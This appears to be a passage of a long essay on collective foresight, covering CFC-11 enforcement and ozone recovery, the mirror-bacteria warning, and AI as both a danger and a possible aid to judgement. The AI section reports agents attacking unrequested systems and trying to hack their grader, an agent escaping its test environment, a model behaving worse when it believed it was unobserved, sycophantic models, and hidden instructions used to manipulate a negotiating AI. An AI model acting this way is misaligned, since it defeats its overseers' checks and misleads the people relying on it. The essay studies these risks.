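*Recent Trends in Stratospheric Chlorine From Very Short‐Lived Substances* notes that in 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and his colleagues found that CFC-11 emissions had probably been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The increase was about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-profit group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned gas because it was cheaper. Scientists using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan then traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

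The episode did little damage. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the extra gas had hardly affected ozone by the time of the study. Recovery would be delayed by about two years if manufacturers had put much larger amounts into foam and took another ten years to stop. Enforcement worked because a long-lived gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists could detect the cheating from thousands of kilometres away. Inspectors could not detect Soviet biological weapons this way.

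That advantage depends on monitoring stations. Scientists could not locate the rest of the extra CFC-11, partly because large regions have no stations nearby. In November 2026 governments failed to agree on arrangements for new stations or measures against illegal trade. The World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

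Scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

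The size of the hole varies with the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong polar vortex caused the increase. Newman estimates that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air still held as much of the damaging chemicals as in 2000.

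A loophole in the treaty is a bigger worry than one bad year. The limits exempt ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, or feedstocks, for other products. Governments had assumed that 0.5% would leak and that use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical leakage at 3.6%, and *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) quotes the researchers' finding that use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Together, these figures imply about 19 times as much leakage as there would have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and 0.5% had leaked. Reimann and colleagues estimate that the leakage could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Governments postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

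### Bromine and the role of luck

In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), Crutzen considered what would have happened if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. An atom of bromine destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as an atom of chlorine. Chlorine is mostly held in harmless compounds, and only the cold Antarctic clouds release it in large amounts, whereas bromine's compounds break up easily without such clouds. Crutzen thought the result would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause, and he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

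A rough calculation supports him. By 1974 CFCs had added about 0.7 parts per billion of chlorine to the air. The same amount of bromine would have been as destructive as about 40 parts per billion of chlorine, more than ten times the highest level chlorine ever reached. Banning the compounds at that point would not have restored the ozone quickly, because many such gases stay in the air for decades.

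The choice of chlorine was not pure chance, since it was cheaper than bromine. But nobody chose it to protect the ozone layer, so the good outcome is not evidence of foresight. Vasili Arkhipov's presence on the Soviet submarine in 1962 was lucky in the same way. It was also lucky that the British had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to CFCs.

One way to judge how much wisdom contributed to avoiding a disaster is to imagine the same people facing a slightly harsher version of the danger. It took 46 years to get from Midgley's discovery of CFCs to Molina and Rowland's paper, and another 13 to sign a treaty with limits. That was fast enough because CFCs contain chlorine, but it would have been much too slow if industry had used bromine compounds instead. Any list of successes also overstates how well people handle such dangers, because they can study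 only the ones they survived.

### Wisdom or convenient interests

One could argue that humanity became wise in this matter, since governments agreed to limits before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, and paid to protect people not yet born. In 2016, in Kigali, the treaty's members also agreed to use it to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and do almost no harm to ozone but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat says these cuts, together with more efficient cooling, could avoid up to 1°C of warming by the end of the century.

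American officials did not automatically agree that a treaty was in the country's interest. In 1987 Donald Hodel, President Reagan's interior secretary, reportedly suggested relying on hats, sunglasses and sun lotion instead, and officials who favored a treaty had to win the argument.

The alternative explanation is that the treaty served the interests of the countries and companies that mattered most. The best evidence for this comes from climate change. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compared the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases and which the United States never ratified. By the estimates Sunstein used, Kyoto would have cost Americans about $325 billion and brought them about $12 billion in benefits. Americans are very unlikely to have lost most of their wisdom in the ten years between the treaties, so the difference in payoffs is a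 more natural explanation. But those estimates count only benefits to Americans, and a country that cared more about foreigners would have found Kyoto more attractive.

Interests explain the behaviour of the United States and DuPont well. They explain less about the other countries, because American negotiators and their allies had to create many of the incentives through trade restrictions and the fund. Designing those incentives took skill at coordination but did not require anyone to become kinder. Aligned interests can therefore substitute for good motives and make coordination much easier, but they cannot replace knowledge, because no government had any reason to limit CFCs until somebody discovered that they damage the ozone layer.

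The ozone treaty is weak evidence that humanity can handle dangers when restraint requires a large sacrifice. In the failed 1946 talks on atomic energy, each side would have had to risk its own security by going first, and no fund could have compensated it for that risk.

### Applying the one-at-a-time test

Knowledge passes the test, because after 1974 it was enough to bring about the American ban on most CFC sprays. By the government's own figures, it would have justified much more. World production was growing again by the mid-1980s, however, so knowledge was not enough everywhere. Ozone was an easier problem than the imaginary solvent that poisoned the oceans, because one large country gained by acting alone. No country did in the solvent case, so solving it required both knowledge and coordination.

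Without knowledge of the danger, coordination would have achieved nothing, since a treaty organisation in 1960 would have had no reason to discuss refrigerators. Better motives would also have done little before 1974, because Midgley and his employers were replacing poisonous gases with a safer one, and a kinder company would have wanted to sell more of it. After 1974, more concern for the public might have led producers to keep working on substitutes, which could have brought the treaty forward by several years.

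Foresight is harder to judge. Companies could have made it a rule to find out where a long-lasting gas goes before releasing it by the hundred thousand tonnes, even if nobody suspected a threat to ozone. Rowland and Molina had the main answer within about three months of asking the question. But they relied on laboratory measurements and on an understanding of the stratosphere that chemists did not have in 1930, so the rule would probably have saved years rather than decades. The rule would also have worked by producing knowledge, which the test is supposed to hold fixed.

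## Mirror bacteria: a warning given before the technology exists

By the time chemists worked out what CFCs do to ozone, industry was making nearly a million tonnes of them a year. In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to stop a danger much earlier, warning in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Some of the scientists had spent years working towards making such bacteria.

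### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which could be used in long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of these molecules at once.

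Immune systems recognise invaders largely by how molecules fit together, and a mirror-image molecule does not fit where the normal one would. A mirror bacterium might therefore go mostly unnoticed in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could kill simply by multiplying unchecked, without producing a poison.

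Adamala and colleagues could not rule out deadly infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. They thought drugs and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across all the world's ecosystems. They gave no probabilities and called their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

### How the researchers changed their minds

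In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. "Everybody thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), adding that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. A team that included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, won grants of about $4 million that year to pursue the idea, according to *The Doomsday Organism* (Zadeh).

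A 1992 letter to *Science*, quoted by Smith (2025) in *Opening remarks*, had already pointed out that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life and urged chemists to consider this before starting. Few took up the problem, because the technology seemed remote. Some enthusiasts even argued that the same property made mirror life safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, who later signed the warning about mirror bacteria, had proposed mirror life in their book *Regenesis* as a safely contained system because it would not interact with other organisms.

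The doubts that had an effect came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose research on biological dangers came to include mirror life. He grew more worried as he read. In February 2022 he described his concerns over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman did not find one, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he consulted.

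Over the next two years a growing group tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Most of those who eventually signed the warning had been sceptical at first. The immunologist Timothy Hand reasoned that the body can make antibodies against any shape, so it should be able to handle mirror bacteria. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier step at which immune cells detect an invader, because the sensors they use are themselves handed. Glass told Ornes that he felt ill as he realised where twenty years of his own work might lead.

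### What the scientists asked for

The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and they published a 299-page technical report with the article. They thought mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. In Think Global Health in 2025, two of them estimated that it was 10 to 30 years away.

They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The recommendation covered organisms designed to survive only in a laboratory, since accidents happen and somebody could later remove the safeguards. They asked funders to refuse support for such work and governments to consider laws against it. They also wanted limits on a few steps towards a mirror cell, but proposed no new restrictions on making ordinary mirror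 molecules for medicine.

The article presented its proposals as a starting point for discussion. In February 2025, researchers, funders and policymakers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and drew up a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. By April, 96 people from more than 20 countries had endorsed it. Conferences followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September.

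The choice of Asilomar recalled a 1975 meeting there, where geneticists agreed to restrict their own experiments on recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms. American government rules followed in June 1976. The geneticists were setting safety conditions for a technique that already existed and that many of them wanted to use, whereas the mirror life group wants mirror bacteria never to be created.

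Official bodies responded more quickly than usual. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists many of the responses. Germany's commission for biological safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. In February 2026 an American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers asked for clear "red lines" and perhaps a dedicated global forum, according to United Nations University.

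Some research funders have also changed their policies. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large American funder of science, says it will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports similar decisions by several other American funders, while Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

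None of these statements is legally binding, and in October 2026 MacKenzie and colleagues still described international legislation as a future possibility. But the voluntary restraint seems to be holding, since Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism.

### The scientists who disagree

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror bacteria were at "about position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity. He thinks they would do badly in the wild because they could not use most of the food that other organisms eat and would face fierce competition for the rest.

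The scientists who gave the warning reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that even slow growth adds up if nothing eats the bacteria. A population that doubled only once a month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. But growth stops when the food runs out, so Ellington's point about competition still matters to how large the population would get. Nobody has measured that size, and the obvious way to do so would be to create mirror bacteria.

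Other critics point out that some sugars on the surface of ordinary germs already come in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognises both. They want experiments on how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues suggested the same research, which needs no mirror organism, though the two sides expect different results.

Alexander Titus, a member of an American national commission on biotechnology, raised a separate objection, telling Zadeh that a doomsday scenario distracts from real and measurable biological threats. This would be a strong argument against spending billions on the threat of mirror life, but it is a weak one against refusing to fund a project whose expected benefits are small.

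Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, raises the most practical objection. He thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and wants people to distinguish them sharply from mirror molecules. His laboratory has worked for a decade on a mirror version of one piece of cell machinery, which might make new drugs more cheaply. Adamala and others would draw the line at that machinery, because having it would make a mirror cell much easier to build. The promise to leave medical research alone therefore does not settle Zhu's objection. Ornes found that even researchers who accept that the worst case is possible disagree about where to draw the line.

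More data might not end this dispute. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by former members of a US government advisory board on biosecurity, recalls that well-meaning experts often failed to agree about risky virus research because weighing risks against benefits depends partly on values. Esvelt thinks that a small fraction of the economy is not worth risking the entire future of humanity. Ellington asks whether anyone should have stopped the transistor because of what social media would one day do to young people. His example fits Zhu's machinery better than it fits mirror bacteria, because the transistor had no easy substitute, whereas Adamala and colleagues argue that people can get the main benefits of mirror bacteria in other ways.

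### Foresight or knowledge

People are acting on the danger of mirror bacteria at least a decade before it could arrive, but it is hard to separate foresight from knowledge in this case. In 2019 the synthetic biologists did not know how an immune system would respond to the bacteria they proposed to create, and the immunologists who knew the relevant facts had never heard of the proposal. When the two groups talked, most of the biologists gave up the idea without any pressure, which suggests that knowledge alone would have been enough for them.

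Foresight would have given the agencies a reason to consult an immunologist. If, after the 1992 letter, they had made this a rule before funding any work on mirror life, the change of mind could have come several years earlier. The rule would have cost almost nothing. It would have worked by producing knowledge, as a rule about long-lasting gases would have for CFCs. Instead, a private foundation paid someone to look for catastrophic risks, and it happened to do so while the technology was still far away.

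Better coordination alone would not have stopped research toward mirror bacteria in 2019, because the countries involved were all funding it and saw no reason to stop. Better motives would not have helped either, because the researchers already wanted to develop new medicines and understand how life works.

All of this assumes the danger is real. If Ellington is right, there was little danger for any kind of wisdom to reduce, and the restraint has prevented some interesting biology research.

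### If there were more to gain

The arms race between countries A and B helps show why a warning was enough. In the version with a shared risk of catastrophe, building gave a country an edge worth 10 points and a risk that took away only 0.4. If the edge were worth only 0.1 points, building would leave the country 0.3 points worse off, whatever its rival did. Each government would then hold back without a treaty, as long as it knew about the risk. If the edge is worth more than 0.4 points, a government will build even if it fully believes the warning.

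Mirror bacteria seem to fall well below that threshold. Adamala told Zadeh that the work was meant to help researchers understand every step required to make life, which they can pursue with ordinary cells. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria. No government is known to be racing to make them, and a weapon that might infect the attacker's own people and crops has little military appeal. The scientists who gave the warning were among the few able to do the work, so they could act on their own warning, whereas the Franck Report had to persuade a government at war.

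It also helped that there were few laboratories to persuade. Suppose each laboratory able to create a mirror bacterium has an independent 5% chance, over ten years, of deciding that the warning is mistaken and going ahead. The chance that all of them hold back is 77% with five laboratories and 0.6% with a hundred. The UN's scientific advisers expect progress to make mirror life cheaper to create, so that a wider range of people might attempt it. A larger group may also include someone who wants to cause harm, and no warning would deter that person.

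Experience with dangerous viruses shows how restraint weakens when scientists have more at stake. From 2014 to 2017, the US National Institutes of Health paused funding for certain experiments on viruses that could cause pandemics. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that a number of papers appeared as soon as the pause ended, as if the work had continued in the background. Virologists wanted those results, and their careers depended on publishing. She therefore thinks the effort on mirror life should now turn to funders and publishers, whom scientists need, though she concedes this would stop only legitimate work.

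States could secretly break a ban on mirror life, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons, because the work can happen inside an ordinary laboratory. Experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that existing surveillance for biological threats could not detect mirror life. MacKenzie and colleagues propose a test that uses polarised light, but it would find an organism only after somebody had made it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore advises openness. It argues that secrecy is infeasible because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and that an effort limited to American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. It recommends that the United States approach China first.

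Commercial interests could also make mirror organisms harder to restrict later. Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror organisms are perfectly contained and asking the public to trust it. DuPont fought limits on CFCs while it was selling them and had no profitable substitute. A law against mirror organisms would be easiest to pass now, while no company has a product to defend.

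## Artificial intelligence as new power and as a possible source of wisdom

Unlike the scientists who gave up mirror bacteria, the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) stand to make a great deal of money from their work, and several of their leaders say openly that it could bring disaster. One of them is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei expects humanity to receive almost unimaginable power soon, and finds it deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it".

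### Amodei's five dangers

Amodei describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million such geniuses suddenly appeared.

| Danger | Amodei's main remedies | What is mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems pursue harmful goals of their own | Better training, methods for looking inside the systems, laws that make companies disclose problems | Knowledge, and coordination between companies |
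| Individuals use AI to kill on a large scale | Filters on AI systems, checks on orders for DNA, faster vaccines | Good motives, in a few people |
| Governments or companies use AI to seize power | Keeping advanced chips from China, arming democracies, limits on how democracies use AI | Good motives, in powerful people |
| Mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth | Better data on jobs, progressive taxes, philanthropy | Foresight, and good motives among the rich |
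| Side effects that nobody has predicted | Using AI to anticipate them | Knowledge and foresight |

Biology worries Amodei most. At present, the people able to release a plague are mostly trained scientists with careers to lose, and hardly any of them want to, while a disturbed loner who might want to lacks the skill. If 10,000 people have the skill, each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using it for mass murder, and every attempt succeeds, the yearly risk is 0.1%. If AI gave the skill to a million people who were each ten times as likely to try, the risk would be about 63%. Amodei admits that real attackers might lack the patience for months of laboratory work, but he calls this "very flimsy protection".

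Amodei's remedies for this danger restrict access and do not try to change motives. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. A company that drops its filters saves that money while everybody shares the risk, so he foresees a prisoner's dilemma and thinks governments may have to step in.

At the end of the essay he writes that survival will depend on "our character and our determination as a species". Few of his proposals would improve anyone's character, though he urges the rich to give more away. His plans for the character of AI are much more detailed. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that explains the values it should hold, in the hope that good values will carry over to situations that no list of rules could cover. If this worked, it would give AI good motives without changing human ones.

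### A warning from inside the race

Amodei concedes that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to list AI companies among the dangers. He justifies building the technology by arguing that stopping it is "fundamentally untenable". The method is simple, so if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He would rather deny China advanced chips for a few years and let democracies use the lead to build AI more carefully.

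This explains why one company's withdrawal might achieve little, but it gives outsiders no reason to trust the company that stays. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) adds that an "intelligence explosion" is one of the promises of the AI boom. A warning that a product may soon become overwhelmingly powerful can also attract investors.

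Amodei gave a fuller answer in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks a careful company improves the others through what he calls a Race to the Top. For example, when recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in it. He admits to "a real tension", because the method works best for the leading company, and leading also speeds up the whole field.

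Suppose four AI companies each add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of 8, and a fifth, more careful company joins and adds 1. The fifth company makes the world safer only if it reduces the others' combined risk by more than 1 point, or an eighth. If it also makes the others hurry, it has to improve their practices enough to offset that added risk too. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people best placed to estimate them work for the companies.

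### Leaders who warn and keep building

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suggested a limit in May 2023, long before Amodei's essay. In *Governance of superintelligence*, its leaders wrote that companies might agree on a maximum yearly rate of improvement for the most capable AI. They still favored building superintelligence despite the risks because they expected it to lead to a much better world, and because they thought stopping it would take something like global surveillance, which might fail anyway.

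In January 2026 Amodei rejected any substantial slowdown, but by September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up work on its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did.

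Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports that it is voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. They also said that OpenAI had paused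 work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

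They suggest perplexity as the metric. It measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one-eighth, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models,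 GPT-4o and o3, that a limit on loss alone would have treated the same. They had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

On the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

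### Checking a slowdown

All these proposals need a way to check whether companies are complying. Inspection was also the sticking point in the 1946 plan to control atomic energy, and the first serious attempt to look inside an AI company met a similar problem. METR, an independent tester of AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that a year's progress in benchmark scores would earlier have taken two years, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help, with substantial uncertainty. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers go faster. The evidence that would best show outsiders how close the danger is could therefore also speed up the race.

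Measuring computing power might reveal less. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log everything its chips do and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts this share from 66% to 20%. They think simple logs would be too easy to cheat, but stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Even if that means six percentage points of all computing, a company reporting 20% could be using at most about 26%, far below 66%.

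Companies would also have a reason to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and hard to cheat, but would restrict safety research. They allow exceptions for safety work and prefer to err on the strict side. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing similar figures, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee it.

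### Which kind of wisdom is short

Nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI systems much more capable than people. Amodei compares training an AI system to growing something. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers altered a model's internal state so that it believed nobody was testing it, and it behaved worse. A model may therefore do well in a safety test only because it recognised the test. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with present methods would end in extinction. Amodei thinks this treats a theory about incentives as proof, but he agrees that the danger is real. Capabilities are also improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

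If someone discovered a cheap and reliable method of controlling AI, most companies would adopt it without a treaty, since they don't want to sell products that disobey their owners. That knowledge would remove most of the first danger in Amodei's table. It would not reduce the third and could make it worse, because a dictator would have a more dependable tool.

More knowledge could also help if it showed that the pessimists are right. If every company and government were sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, none would have a reason to build it, just as no government would have wanted a bomb that ignited the atmosphere. At present each company judges the risk for itself, and the companies least worried about it are likely to go furthest in developing superintelligence.

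Company leaders say they would go more slowly if others did, which suggests that coordination is scarce. Coordination would give them more time, but Amodei says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, coordination alone would have failed the one-at-a-time test in 2023, much as it did for the imaginary solvent, and would pass it now only because companies can use the time to gain knowledge.

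Motives are harder to judge. A leader who cared only about humanity might still choose to build the technology carefully if they believed that rivals would build it anyway. If that belief is correct, better motives would not stop the race. But the belief is very convenient for people whose wealth depends on building, and a more disinterested person might test it harder. OpenAI's pause in September is some evidence that a company can hold back alone, at least for a while. Foresight is lacking too. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders anticipated that limits would be needed, but three and a half years later they still had not said where the first one should be.

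### AI that improves human judgement

The hopeful view is that AI could also make people wiser. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that some uses of AI reduce existential risk and that people should deliberately speed up their development. These uses include tools that help people understand a fast-changing situation, help rivals negotiate and keep agreements, or address particular dangers, such as by automating research on controlling AI. Developers could bring these tools into use sooner by collecting the right training data, giving them more computing power and helping governments adopt them.

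The timing of protective tools could matter a great deal. Suppose a new danger carries a 10% chance of catastrophe each year until a protective tool arrives. The total risk is 19% if the tool arrives two years after the danger, 10% if it arrives one year after, and zero if it arrives first.

The best evidence on forecasting comes from *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which 991 people forecast real events with an AI assistant. One group's assistant followed the methods of the best human forecasters, another's was deliberately overconfident, and a control group had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter over the control. Even the overconfident assistant helped, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having something to reason with. Such tools would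 supply knowledge and some foresight, but they would not make officials act on a forecast, which officials in New Orleans failed to do.

The most developed experiment in using AI for coordination is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Five people each wrote down their opinion on a political question in Britain. An AI system drafted several group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest support. The participants criticised this statement, and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. But the participants were paid strangers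 with nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas in the arms race between countries A and B, each government does better by building even if the two can easily word a joint statement.

Verification would address that problem directly, but inspections can reveal too much, as Soviet leaders feared in 1946 and Anthropic feared with METR's report. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2025) have proposed a possible solution, in which two parties would give their secrets to an AI model that keeps no memory and can release only what they have agreed on, such as whether a company stayed under its limit. Governments could use this to coordinate without trusting each other. They would still have to trust the model, and a model that could recognise when it was being tested might also have learned to deceive its examiners.

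Psychologists Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann, with computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio, want to make AI itself wise. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, first circulated in 2024, they define wisdom as the ability to handle problems too uncertain, novel or complex to solve by calculation. They think AI most lacks metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking, which includes noticing the limits of one's knowledge, looking for other points of view and adapting to the context. Humility about one's own forecasts is close to foresight, and taking other people's perspectives could help with coordination. The proposal comes closest to Russell's idea of wisdom as a sense of proportion. It is a research programme and does not yet show that a wise machine would make its users wiser.

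The market may even reward companies whose AI flatters users over those whose AI gives good advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better.

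### Whether better reasoning also adds power

Persson and Savulescu feared that making people cleverer would give a malicious minority better weapons, and the same objection applies to AI that reasons well. Amodei describes a "virtual Bismarck", an AI strategist that could advise a government on diplomacy and war. Democracies might need one for their defence, but a dictator could use it to seize power. Better forecasts would help someone planning an attack as much as the people trying to prevent it.

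Experiments already show an overlap between AI's helpful and manipulative uses. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A system that can find wording a group will accept could also help a propagandist persuade that group. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents did better overall, but some participants used hidden instructions to manipulate the opposing AI.

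Forethought's emphasis on timing is one reply, because a tool that adds to power can still be worth having if it arrives before the danger it guards against. This is Bostrom's policy of differential technological development, which requires someone to tell protective tools from dangerous ones in advance. That is easier for some tools than for others. An AI inspector works only when both sides submit to it, so it is of little use to a government that wants no agreement. A forecasting tool is useful to anyone, so it adds more power relative to the wisdom it provides.

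Another reply is that nearly everyone would lose from human extinction, so giving all sides better judgement should help more than it harms. This argument is strongest for accidents and races that nobody wants, and weak for attackers who want destruction, because better judgement would help them cause it.

Amodei hopes to use AI to anticipate and prevent problems that people cannot foresee, but only in a world with "powerful AI that we trust not to kill us". If people must reach that world before they can trust such AI, they cannot rely on it for the wisdom to get there. The usual response is to rely for as long as possible on systems too weak to be dangerous. The models in the forecasting and mediation experiments were helpful even though they were far weaker than those of 2026. They would probably be less useful for the hardest job on Forethought's list, working out how to control much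 stronger models.
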